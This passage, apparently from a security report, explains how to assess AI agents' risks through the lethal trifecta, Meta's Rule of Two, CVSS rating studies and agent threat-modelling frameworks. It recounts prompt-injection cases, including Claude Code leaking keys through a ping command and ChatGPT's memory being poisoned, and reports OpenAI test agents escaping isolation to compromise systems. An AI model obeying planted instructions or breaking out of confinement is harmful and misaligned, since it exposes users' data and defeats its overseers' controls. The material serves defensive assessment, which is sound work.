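They usually responded by giving the agent less freedom. Fifteen replaced some of its choices with fixed steps or fixed output formats, nine limited the data or tools it could use, and seven required a person to approve or revise its actions. Fourteen added checks on its work, often by a second language model. But 17 worried that their controls were inconsistent, because many of these controls relied on language models and could fail as unpredictably as the agent. Ten said they struggled to assess the risks at all, for instance because they had no reliable set of right answers to test against.

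All of this comes from the accounts of developers at one company. Lee and colleagues also recruited people who had already worked on the risks of agents, so the average developer is probably less careful.

One developer set an unusually precise limit: the agent could use a confidential sales database and Google Search, but never in combination, because Google was not approved to receive the data. Other practitioners have turned much the same idea into general rules that a team without senior colleagues can apply.

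### The lethal trifecta

The best known of these rules comes from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all three of the following:

1. access to private data;
2. exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
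3. the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

Prompt injection may let an attacker direct the agent, but the attacker still needs something to steal and a way to get it out. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails. Willison advises people who connect their own tools to avoid combining all three. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

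His evidence is a list of 17 products that researchers had shown to be vulnerable, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. The suppliers fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. The list is a good reason to take the pattern seriously. But because it includes only successful attacks, it doesn't show how many agents with all three features have come to no harm, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of an attack.

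The trifecta is most useful when each tool looks harmless by itself. It can also reveal that a single tool does too much. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It could read private code, publish proposed changes, and read public problem reports, which anyone can write.

An assessor can see in seconds that the shop's assistant fails the test, because it reads strangers' emails, looks up customers and sends replies. It would still fail if the shop limited the database account to the records of the customer who wrote in, because those records are also private data. A thief could then get little beyond his own address unless he posed as someone else, but the trifecta gives only a yes or no and doesn't measure how much could be stolen.

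The third condition is also harder to check than it looks. Willison warns that just loading an image can send data to an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a subtler case involving Claude Code, a programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. The agent followed instructions hidden in a code file to read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address delivered the keys to the attacker. An assessor who trusted the approval system would have concluded that the agent had no unsupervised way to send data out.

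### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of damage. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three properties should not act on its own, and a person or some other reliable check must supervise it. Changing state means altering something, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. A new session begins when the model restarts with none of the earlier text in its context.

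Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's email. A spam message tells it to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this attack by letting the assistant read only email from trusted senders, by denying it access to real private data, or by having a person check messages to anyone the user does not already trust.

The shop has fewer options. Its assistant has to read strangers' emails and needs the order records to be of much use, so an employee would have to approve the replies, which is the work the shop wanted to avoid. Meta accepts that some agents will not fit the rule easily, such as those that run unsupervised in the background.

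The two rules can disagree about the same agent:

| Agent | Willison's trifecta | Meta's Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads strangers' emails and customer records, and can open any web page | Fails | Fails |
| Reads strangers' emails and customer records, and can delete records but send nothing | Passes | Fails |
| Reads strangers' emails, holds no private data, and can post on the shop's public page | Passes | Passes |
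| Takes instructions only from staff, and can delete customer records | Passes | Passes |

The second agent shows what Meta added. A stranger could use it to destroy the customer list without stealing anything.

The third agent could still do damage, since a stranger's email might get it to publish an insult or a false offer in the shop's name. Willison raised a similar objection soon after Meta published the rule, arguing in *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025) that untrustworthy input combined with the power to change things is not safe, even without access to anything sensitive. He also recognised that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta, however, claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

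The fourth agent could cause harm without an attacker. It could misunderstand a request and delete the wrong records, much as the IBM agent went looking for the root folder. Meta says that the rule does not cover an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user who approves a warning without reading it can defeat the rule.

Memory also complicates the rule, which applies to one session at a time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a malicious document or website planted an instruction in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker through an invisible image. An assessor who looked at just a later session might find only the user's messages and conclude that the agent was handling trusted input.

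People also word these rules differently, which can change the result. The one-sentence version on Willison's page *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* counts any external communication, even if it couldn't carry data to a thief. An agent that can message only the shop's own warehouse would meet that condition but probably not the original one. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos summarises the third property in the Rule of Two as "changing state externally", without mentioning communication. Read literally, that wording might let through an agent that can only open web pages, although a page's address can carry stolen data. An assessor who reports that an agent passed should therefore quote the version used.

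### Treating the model as untrusted

The trifecta and the Rule of Two both start from a list of what the agent can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* advises treating the model as untrusted, which leads to a different test. The assessor assumes the model will request the worst action it can, then checks whether something outside the model would block it.

To apply this to the shop, the assessor first needs a written policy, for example that a reply may contain only the records of the customer who wrote in. A separate program must then apply the policy to every request, and the model must be unable to alter the program or the policy. If the model requests the whole customer list and the program refuses, the paper does not count this as a security failure. Operating systems already treat ordinary programs this way.

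The principle covers mistakes as well as attacks, because it applies whatever the cause of a bad request. OpenAI similarly advises businesses that controls must keep working when agents are "mistaken or misaligned". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with some safeguards reduced, got around their isolation. They compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper presents this as a case of agents exploiting the systems meant to confine them, whereas an assessor using the trifecta would have been looking for text from a stranger.

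McKerchar reaches the same position by analogy with malicious software. About a decade ago, he writes, security teams stopped trying to keep all of it out, assumed some would get in, and concentrated on limiting the damage. He recommends doing the same with language models. This lesson concerns access and containment, where experience carries over best. But this is one practitioner's view, and some of his advice favours the kind of monitoring software that Sophos sells.

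Real attacks provide some support for the principle. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks and finds that in every one the system failed to control where information could go. However, the researchers chose the attacks and explained them afterwards, so the analysis does not show that an assessor using the principle would have found the weaknesses beforehand.

The principle also takes far more work to apply than the trifecta, and the result depends on how good the policy is. If the policy lets an agent hold a password and use the internet, McKerchar notes, confining the agent to a restricted environment will not stop it from leaking the password. The enforcing program will also allow a harmful action if the policy permits it. Claude Code had a check outside the model, but the people who set it up had decided that "ping" was safe.

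## How often security experts agree, and how often they are right

Rating studies give some evidence of whether experts agree and whether their verdicts are right, which interviews can't show. Researchers give many people the same security problem and compare their answers with one another or with an answer key.

If two assessors rate the same threat differently, and the threat has a correct rating, at least one of them is wrong. Two assessors who disagree about 40% of threats must therefore have an average error rate of at least 20%. Good agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy than poor agreement is of error, because experts who agree may share a mistake.

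### Scoring the same vulnerability

Most of the evidence concerns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scoring rubric that companies use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The assessor answers eight questions about a vulnerability:

- how close the attacker must get, from physical contact to anywhere on a network (Attack Vector);
- whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control (Attack Complexity);
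- what access the attacker needs beforehand (Privileges Required);
- whether another person has to take part (User Interaction);
- whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component (Scope);
- how much harm the attack does to confidentiality, integrity and availability, with one question for each.

A fixed formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. A score from 4 to 6.9 is medium severity, 7 to 8.9 is high, and 9 or more is critical.

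FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, intends a flaw to get the same score whoever scores it. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested this on 196 people who had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. Each person scored four of eight real flaws from written descriptions. The researchers took the correct answers from FIRST's worked examples of similar flaws.

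| Flaw | Question | Official answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | Attack Vector | Network | about 70% |
| Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local | about 60% |
| Intercepted network traffic | Attack Vector | Network | about 60% |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 76% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 58% |
| Both cross-site scripting flaws | Scope | Changed | about 40% |
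| SQL injection, Acrobat and Chrome | Scope | Unchanged | about 60% |

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets malicious code to run in a visitor's browser. In the stored version, the code sits on a web page and runs for anyone who opens it. Assessors disagreed about whether opening the page counts as taking part in the attack. With typical answers to the other questions, such a flaw scores 6.1 (medium) if the assessor says it does and 7.2 (high) if not.

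The answers on Scope are the most worrying. For each flaw, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged", so the majority was right about three flaws and wrong about the two cross-site scripting flaws. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." A company that added more raters and took a vote would only have become more confident in the wrong answer on those two flaws.

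Wunder and colleagues chose flaws and questions that experienced users had already called contentious, so disagreement about an ordinary batch of flaws is probably lower, though unlikely to be negligible. They also describe an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, in which 384 people rated mostly random flaws and 38% of the ratings differed in severity from those in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

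Some people also worked backwards from the score they wanted. One participant, scoring a minor weakness, reported arbitrarily choosing the "physical" Attack Vector to get a low score. That score reflected a judgement the participant had already made from experience.

The online shop's assistant would give raters similar trouble. Suppose a stranger's email sometimes makes it reveal other customers' addresses. One assessor might say that the model's unpredictability is a condition outside the attacker's control, which makes the complexity high. Another might say that the attacker can simply send more emails. They could also differ over whether the database is part of the vulnerable component. If they agree on everything else (a remote attacker with no prior access, no other person involved, and serious harm to confidentiality only), the CVSS formula gives these scores:

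| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 7.5 (high) | 8.6 (high) |
| High complexity | 5.9 (medium) | 6.8 (medium) |

An agent's danger also depends heavily on its surroundings, and CVSS has optional questions for adjusting a score to local conditions. *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics* describes an experiment in which 29 master's students found these adjustments significantly harder on a network divided into segments than on a flat one.

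### The same people nine months later

Nine months after the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again. The descriptions had not changed, but 68% of these participants gave at least one flaw a different severity. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 27 up and 24 down, so the participants had not simply become stricter.

CVSS has the consistency that Dawes valued in formulas, but only in how it combines the answers. The inconsistency was in the answers themselves.

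If a company reassesses an agent after a year and its risk rating has fallen from high to medium, the company should check which answers changed and why, because the agent may be no safer than before.

### What experience adds

In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, neither years of using CVSS nor people's own estimates of how well they knew its official documents made a difference to how many answers they got right. Those who consulted the documents while scoring did better, as did those who knew the official ruling on seven awkward cases. About 30% of participants had never read the documents. Together, all the participant characteristics the researchers measured explained only 12% of the variation in results.

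*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) directly compared 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 security students, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. None of them had scored vulnerabilities with version 3 of CVSS before. They all attended the same introductory seminar, then had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities from short descriptions. The researchers compared their answers with scores from the FIRST experts who define CVSS. They left out the Scope metric because those experts disagree about it.

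On the harder questions, between 30% and 60% of answers were wrong, depending on the question and the group. Most wrong answers were one step away from the correct answer, and the final scores were only slightly off. Security knowledge clearly helped, as security students and professionals had substantially lower odds of error than the computer science students on most questions.

Professional experience improved accuracy much less. The professionals were about as accurate as the security students on every question except User Interaction, where their odds of error were about 60% lower. The researchers suggest this is because professionals have seen how people respond to system warnings.

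Among the thirteen professionals who described their backgrounds, each extra year of experience reduced the odds of error by 14% on User Interaction and 20% on Privileges Required, with no clear effect on the other five questions. Knowing about attack techniques roughly halved the odds of error on Attack Vector and Attack Complexity. The group is very small, but the pattern resembles the fractionated expertise that Kahneman and Klein describe.

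The two studies are compatible, because someone can score ten vulnerabilities a week for years without learning that FIRST would have answered differently. Just over half the respondents in the survey by Wunder et al. had colleagues who regularly reviewed their scores, but those colleagues may have misread the same question. Kahneman and Klein warn about practice without feedback, which would be easy to provide here because the official answers are published.

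Confidence was a weak guide to accuracy. The professionals and security students were confident in about half of their assessments, and confident answers were reliably more accurate on only two of the seven questions, those about confidentiality and integrity. Allodi and colleagues describe a computer science student who reported being confident but got all seven answers wrong for a flaw in a fax program.

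*Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* reports a test with 389 online participants in which software that highlighted keywords did not consistently make them more accurate at scoring vulnerabilities.

### Correct scores and real attacks

These studies count an expert's answer as right when it matches a committee's. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, says that it measures severity, not risk, but Wunder and colleagues found that 56% of the people they surveyed used it in risk assessments and 59% used it to decide what to fix first.

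Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, questioned that practice by comparing official scores with records of exploits. In related work, they estimated the effects of different repair policies. Fixing the roughly 100 vulnerabilities included in exploit kits, which are attack packages that criminals sell, would reduce the risk from attempted attacks by 40%. Following the payment card industry's rule, which relies on CVSS scores, would mean looking at more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and reduce the risk by 4%. An assessor could therefore agree with the committee on every answer and still predict criminals' behaviour poorly.

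There are few known outcomes against which to test expert judgement, but people can sometimes measure something close to them. *Experiences from Using Indicators to Validate Expert Judgments in Security Risk Analysis* (2012) describes one attempt, in which researchers collected data on measurable indicators to check experts' likelihood estimates.

### Weighting experts by test questions

When experts give different estimates, someone has to decide whom to believe. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, describe weighting experts by their calibration as the natural approach in cyber security. The best-known method for this comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke. Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions whose answers the organiser knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't.

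For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between low and middle 45% of the time, between middle and high another 45%, and above the high value the remaining 5%. The organiser counts where the true answers fell and calculates

D = 2 × N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of test questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals, and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck. With 20 test questions, three experts might look like this:

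| Expert | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Expert B is slightly overconfident, but that could easily be chance. Expert C's ranges missed the truth half the time, and C would normally get no weight. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

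The method corrects for the habit of trusting whoever is most senior or sounds most certain. Its weak point is the test questions, which need to resemble the real ones. Some good test questions about an agent are easy to make. For example, the shop could ask its assessors to predict how many of 100 copies of a malicious email will make the assistant reveal an address, then send the emails. Accurate predictions would justify giving an assessor's judgement more weight on how the model behaves, but not on whether criminals will attack the shop.

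### Pooling opinions

Most organisations have no test questions and simply combine their experts' opinions. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis*, Miller, Appleby and colleagues (2013) studied how this affects disagreement. They showed 39 experienced practitioners from government and industry an invented but realistic government computer system and ten ways to attack it. Working alone, each expert ranked the attacks by how hard they would be to carry out undetected.

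Individual experts disagreed widely about how hard the ten attacks were. One attack received every rank from easiest to hardest, and nine of the ten received at least eight different ranks. The answer a manager got from a single expert would have depended heavily on which expert they asked. The experts came from seven professional groups, and agreement within a group ranged from 0.33 to 0.88 on Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The groups' average rankings mostly agreed with one another.

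Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it can't remove an error that most people share, such as the majority's mistake about cross-site scripting. The ten attacks had no known right order, so the exercise shows that averages are steadier but not that they are more accurate. Miller and colleagues point out that the most consistent group may just have been people who work in the same office. They add that an expert far from the average may be less skilled than the others, or may know about something new.

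The Delphi method gives an expert who knows something the others don't a chance to explain it. Experts first answer separately. The organiser then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and everyone answers again. The rounds continue until the experts agree or reach a set limit. If one of the shop's assessors knows that merely loading an image can send data to an attacker, the others can learn this and change their ratings. Anonymity reduces deference, because the assessors judge the argument without knowing whether it came from the head of security or the newest recruit. But people may also move towards the average just because it is the average, so agreement at the end is weaker evidence than the same agreement would have been at the start.

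An assessor who rates difficulty as "medium" may be sure that it is medium or may have no idea what it is. Interval-valued ratings distinguish these cases by having the assessor mark a range on a scale from 0 to 100. A range of 10 to 90 has the same midpoint as 45 to 55 but expresses much more uncertainty.

In *Exploring how Component Factors and their Uncertainty Affect Judgements of Risk*, Ellerby, McCulloch and colleagues (2019) analysed ratings from 38 experts at CESG, then the information security arm of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The experts used ranges to rate individual steps in an attack, such as getting past an antivirus program. Their ranges for a step's overall difficulty were narrower when the public often heard about attacks of that type, and wider when the experts were unsure how technically demanding the step was or how easily an attacker could go unnoticed.

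An organisation can use this to see where to look further before it relies on a rating. It doesn't make the rating more accurate, and a narrow range can still miss the true answer, as Expert C's did. Checking the ranges would again require questions with known answers.

### Experts who review AI systems

The studies so far involved conventional computer systems. Two recent studies measured agreement between experts reviewing AI, but both concerned medicine and neither was mainly about security.

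In *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026), two experts scored each of 75 "skills" for medical research from 0 to 100 and placed it in one of four ranks, from "production ready" to "reject". A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what an AI agent can do. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the skills, was only 0.300. The experts chose the same rank for 28 of the 75 skills (37.3%) and were within one rank for 56.

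The experts' scores differed by 13.8 points on average. The "limited release" rank covers only ten points (75 to 84), so a typical difference was enough to change the decision. All 12 skills that ended up rejected had needed a ruling to settle a disagreement between the experts.

These figures may be worse than a careful organisation would get. The experts had no session beforehand to practise and compare ratings, and "Expert 1" was two people who divided the skills between them. Agreement also varied by type of skill. The experts disagreed about the rank of only one of the 15 skills for designing research protocols, but about all 15 for academic writing.

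However, a practice session does not always help. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a detailed rubric and a 90-minute session of guided discussion and practice. The psychiatrists then rated 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages on eight qualities. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, lower than in the study with no practice session.

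The lowest figure was for whether the chatbot made its own limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 answers that another psychiatrist gave a 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if it didn't claim to be a therapist and suggested seeing one. Both applied their standards consistently. The third cared most about whether a person in distress would keep looking for help after reading the answer.

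Three raters are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists, but the same kind of disagreement could easily arise over the shop's assistant. One assessor might insist that an employee approve every reply, while another thinks it is enough to limit the database account, because the shop also loses customers when replies are slow. They may agree completely about what an attacker could do. More training or another Delphi round would not settle this, and an average of their ratings would represent neither view. The owner has to decide how much risk the shop will accept, and the assessors can then rate the system against that decision.

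Security assessors can settle the factual part of their disagreements by testing a copy of the assistant, whereas the psychiatrists could not find out what an invented patient would have done next. Applying the figure of 0.300, or the lower ones, directly to security assessments of agents would therefore be a mistake. No rating study described here measured agreement on such assessments, and agreement on rubrics made for AI systems is a separate question.

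### Rating a threat that someone else found

Participants in the CVSS studies received descriptions of flaws that somebody had already found, and only had to judge how serious each flaw was. For the fax program, they read that an attacker could use a specially made cover page to run code on the victim's computer. The equivalent for the shop would be a note explaining that a stranger's email can make the assistant send out other customers' addresses, which is the most important thing to know about the system.

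A rating study therefore can't measure recall, since someone might correctly score every threat on a list but never have thought of half of them. The professionals who scored no better than security students might also have been much better at finding the flaws, because research on expertise suggests that experience helps most with noticing that something looks wrong.

The exercise with the government system had the same limitation, although it covered a whole system rather than a single flaw. Six experts from CESG had worked out the original ten attacks in an earlier session, and the researchers then refined them. The 39 experts ranked those ten attacks and were not asked to look for others.

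## Threat modelling methods proposed for AI agents

Since early 2025, several organisations have published methods for finding an agent's threats, the step that rating studies leave out. Most of these organisations accept STRIDE as a starting point but think it misses too much.

### Why STRIDE and experience might not be enough

In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, a blog post for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, Huang (2025) reviews six older methods and finds similar gaps in all of them. The methods offer little guidance on attacks against machine learning, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in the data a model learns from. They are also poorly suited to agents that act unpredictably, pursue the wrong goal or interact with other agents.

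Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. Data poisoning is a form of tampering, so an assessor who put the training data on the diagram and went through the STRIDE list would at least consider it, though STRIDE doesn't explain how such an attack works. Harm without an attacker is a better example of a real gap, because the six STRIDE types mostly describe things an adversary does. An assessor using them on the agent that maximises uptime might never consider that it could disable security updates.

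*Agentic AI* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guides, also argues that STRIDE grew out of traditional software flaws and needs extending to cover AI. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), from a team at Intel, raises the more practical problem that an AI product often depends on datasets and models that other companies built on infrastructure the assessor can't inspect.

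There is good evidence that these threats exist. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) examined 22 studies in which researchers carried out attacks on agents, including several attacks with no close equivalent in ordinary software. A later OWASP report also cites documented real-world incidents and suppliers' security advisories, according to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*.

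Huang argues that a competent person using STRIDE would miss the threats to an agent, but he reports no trial in which people assessed an agent with STRIDE and overlooked something that his own method caught. The case against relying on experience is a little stronger, because the experts in Jamil and colleagues' study found that their knowledge of threats transferred poorly between industries, and some of the IBM developers had no senior colleague to ask. But neither study tested whether experienced people can find the threats to an agent.

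According to a reference card on the web page of SANS's *SEC536*, a security training course, eight of the ten threats on OWASP's short list for agents are basically failures of identity and authorisation. If so, an engineer with long experience of access control should recognise most of them, although the method of attack, such as an email that causes a language model to misuse an account, can still be new.

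### MAESTRO

Huang's method, MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each.

| Layer | What belongs to it | A listed threat | How it might affect the online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | Hidden trigger in the model | A certain phrase makes the rented model misbehave |
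| 2. Data operations | Databases and other stores | Data tampering | Someone alters the order records |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkit for building the agent | Compromised component | A library update contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | Movement from one system to another | A break-in on the web server spreads to the assistant |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Leakage through logs | Customers' addresses pile up in a log that many staff can read |
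| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all the other layers | Evasion of AI security tools | A malicious email gets past an AI filter, if the shop has one |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, applications and other agents | Tool misuse | An email steers the database queries |

The assessor first sorts the system's parts into the layers, then works through each layer's list of threats, adapting them to the system. The assessor then looks for threats that cross layers, rates the likelihood and impact of each threat, plans controls, and keeps monitoring the system once it is running.

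In Huang's example of a cross-layer threat, an attacker exploits a flaw in a container (a package that holds a program and what it needs to run) in layer 4 and gains access to the running agent. The attacker then inserts malicious data into the agent's data store, in layer 2. The next time someone updates the model using that data, it damages the model itself, in layer 1.

In the shop, the last step would probably fail, because the shop rents its model and doesn't train it on order records. But the attacker wouldn't need that step, because the assistant reads the order records every time it answers an email, so a false delivery address or a planted instruction would take effect at once. An assessor who copied Huang's example would therefore describe the wrong attack, but would find this one by using the example as a prompt to ask what else each layer can reach.

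The lists contain 50 threats within layers and five across layers, but none is called prompt injection. Huang mentions prompt injection only in a later section on common agent designs, as a way to make a chatbot produce harmful output. The nearest entries in the layer lists are tool misuse and goal manipulation, and a beginner might not connect either with a customer's email. Huang also tells the assessor to use a risk matrix but does not provide one.

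*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a separate playbook, fills in much of this. Its checklist for layer 1 starts with prompt injection. The playbook expands Huang's six steps into ten phases, each of which should produce a document. For the shop, the documents would include a statement of how much risk the owner accepts, an inventory of components by layer, a map of trust zones, and registers of threats and controls. Every threat of high or critical severity needs at least one control to prevent it and one to detect it.

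The playbook also includes a formula for setting priorities, which multiplies severity, likelihood and the gap in existing controls, then divides by cost. The severity and likelihood scales use words such as "possible" and "likely", so the assessor has to use judgement to choose the numbers. The process requires a lot of paperwork for a simple system, such as an assistant with one database.

### The OWASP guides

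OWASP provides a list of threats with suggested controls and deliberately doesn't prescribe a method. It thinks a formal methodology can put off newcomers, so it advises organisations to choose whichever one suits them, while noting what MAESTRO adds for agents. The newest edition, from December 2025, lists 17 threats, from memory poisoning (T1), in which an attacker plants false information that the agent will later rely on, to supply chain compromise (T17).

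To narrow the list, the assessor answers a series of questions about the agent. The first is whether it decides its own steps, and the second is whether it relies on stored memory. The shop's assistant has no memory of past conversations, so the assessor could set memory poisoning aside for now. If the shop later let the assistant read a customer's earlier emails, the answer would change, because an instruction planted in March could take effect in June.

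OWASP describes almost exactly the shop's main problem, which it calls a "confused deputy" attack: someone tricks an agent into using privileges that the person doesn't have. OWASP's example is an agent that runs database queries. It recommends giving the agent as few privileges as possible and checking whether the person making the request may see the data. This advice restates David C's rule and leads to the restriction the shop needs.

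Other suggested controls are less useful. Against attackers who overwhelm the people supervising an agent (T10), OWASP recommends "advanced human-AI interaction frameworks", which gives a small shop very little guidance. Several controls use a second language model to check the first, and many of the IBM developers were worried about this kind of safeguard.

The threats also overlap, as the STRIDE types do. A stranger's email that makes the assistant fetch another customer's record could count as tool misuse (T2), privilege compromise (T3) or goal manipulation (T6). OWASP discusses agent hijacking under both T2 and T6.

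The 17 threats cover only what is new or different about agents. For everything else, OWASP refers the reader to its other guides on web applications, programming interfaces and language models. An assessor who used only the agent list could miss an ordinary flaw in the shop's website that lets a thief reach the database without using the assistant.

OWASP's other publications serve different purposes:

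- The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released with the help of more than 100 contributors, is a shorter list that it presents as a starting point.
- OWASP's *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) combines the threat list with MAESTRO's layers and applies them to several systems.
- OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, from November 2026, is a guide for people who build and defend agents. It covers secure design, access controls, protection while the agent is running, and testing, so it is more useful for choosing safeguards than for finding threats.

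### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, is a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe it as setting out the steps of an attack and the common techniques for each step. The assessor takes one attack and, for each step, looks for a weakness in the product that would permit it. If the assessor finds one for every step, the attack is possible and belongs in the threat model.

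For the shop, this produces much the same steps as the attack tree's branch for an instruction planted in an email, and all of them are possible with the assistant. Unlike with the attack tree, the assessor can take the techniques from a catalogue instead of having to think of them.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say the drawback of ATLAS is that the assessor has to analyse the product again for each new attack, which requires seeing into every part of it. They are promoting an alternative, so they have a reason to stress the weaknesses of ATLAS, but they also say the two approaches complement each other.

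### Intel's asset-centric method

The Intel team starts from what an attacker might want to read or change. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list eight types of AI asset:

1. inputs, including the user's text and the results of tool calls;
2. outputs, including requests to use a tool;
3. details about outputs, such as confidence scores;
4. datasets;
5. model parameters, the numbers a model learns in training;
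6. criteria for validating or monitoring the model;
7. the results of that validation or monitoring;
8. hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose for the model and its training.

The method also distinguishes nine capabilities an attacker could have over an asset. Four involve reading it, from seeing all of it to noticing when the system uses it. Four involve changing it, and the last is making it unavailable. The finer distinctions matter because an attacker who controls one component usually has weaker control over the whole asset.

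In the case of the shop's assistant, a stranger can write anything in an email, and the email is one component of the model's input. The stranger can therefore *contribute* to the input but can't rewrite the shop's own instructions. Because the output depends on the input, the stranger can also *influence* the queries and replies. The assessor records these capabilities once. If researchers later publish an attack that hides instructions in text too small for a person to notice, the assessor only has to check which capability the attack requires, without examining the shop again. The stranger already has that capability, so the attack is relevant.

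The assessor must also write down what the shop assumes about components from other companies, for example that the model's supplier doesn't let outsiders alter the training data. The shop can't verify this assumption, but once it is written down, the owner can see that the assessment depends on it.

The method extends an existing threat model, so it has to start from vulnerabilities that someone has already found. The categories also need some interpretation. For instance, the paper's examples of validation criteria repeat its examples of inputs word for word, apparently by mistake. The eight types cover only AI assets, so the analyst has to identify other assets, here the shop's reputation and its customers' safety, in another way.

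### The four approaches on the shop's assistant

| Approach | What it would probably draw attention to | What it leaves to the assessor | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Addresses in the logs, and a server break-in that reaches the order records | Deciding which of 55 threats apply, and finding a rating scale | Threats by layer, with ratings and planned controls |
| OWASP's threat list | A customer using the assistant's privileges, and replies nobody can trace | Drawing the system, checking for ordinary flaws and rating the threats | No fixed format, but usually a list of relevant threats and controls |
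| MITRE ATLAS | The steps from a malicious email to a stolen address | Choosing the attacks and finding the weakness behind each step | One path per attack, with the weaknesses marked |
| Asset-centric method | A stranger's influence on the model's input, and reliance on the supplier | Finding the vulnerabilities and judging the harm | A table of vulnerabilities, assets and capabilities, with assumptions about suppliers |

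All four methods could lead an assessor to the database account, but so could STRIDE or the experienced engineer who looks at the plan for ten minutes. For an agent this simple, the new methods mainly add peripheral items, such as the logs and the model's supplier. They would probably add more for an agent that has a long-term memory or takes instructions from other agents, because fewer assessors have seen such agents.

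None of these threat modelling methods provides the likelihood of an attack. MAESTRO requires a likelihood estimate, but the assessor still has to make it without feedback.

### What governments ask for

The most authoritative official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* from May 2026, which agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-authored. It recommends "realistic threat modelling" before an organisation deploys an agent, using up-to-date lists of risks such as those from OWASP and MITRE ATLAS. It also advises organisations to base their tests on the threat model and reassess the risks as attackers change.

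The guidance consists entirely of recommendations and sets no order of steps, rating scale or required document. An organisation could follow it with MAESTRO, with STRIDE plus the OWASP list, or with an experienced engineer who consults ATLAS.

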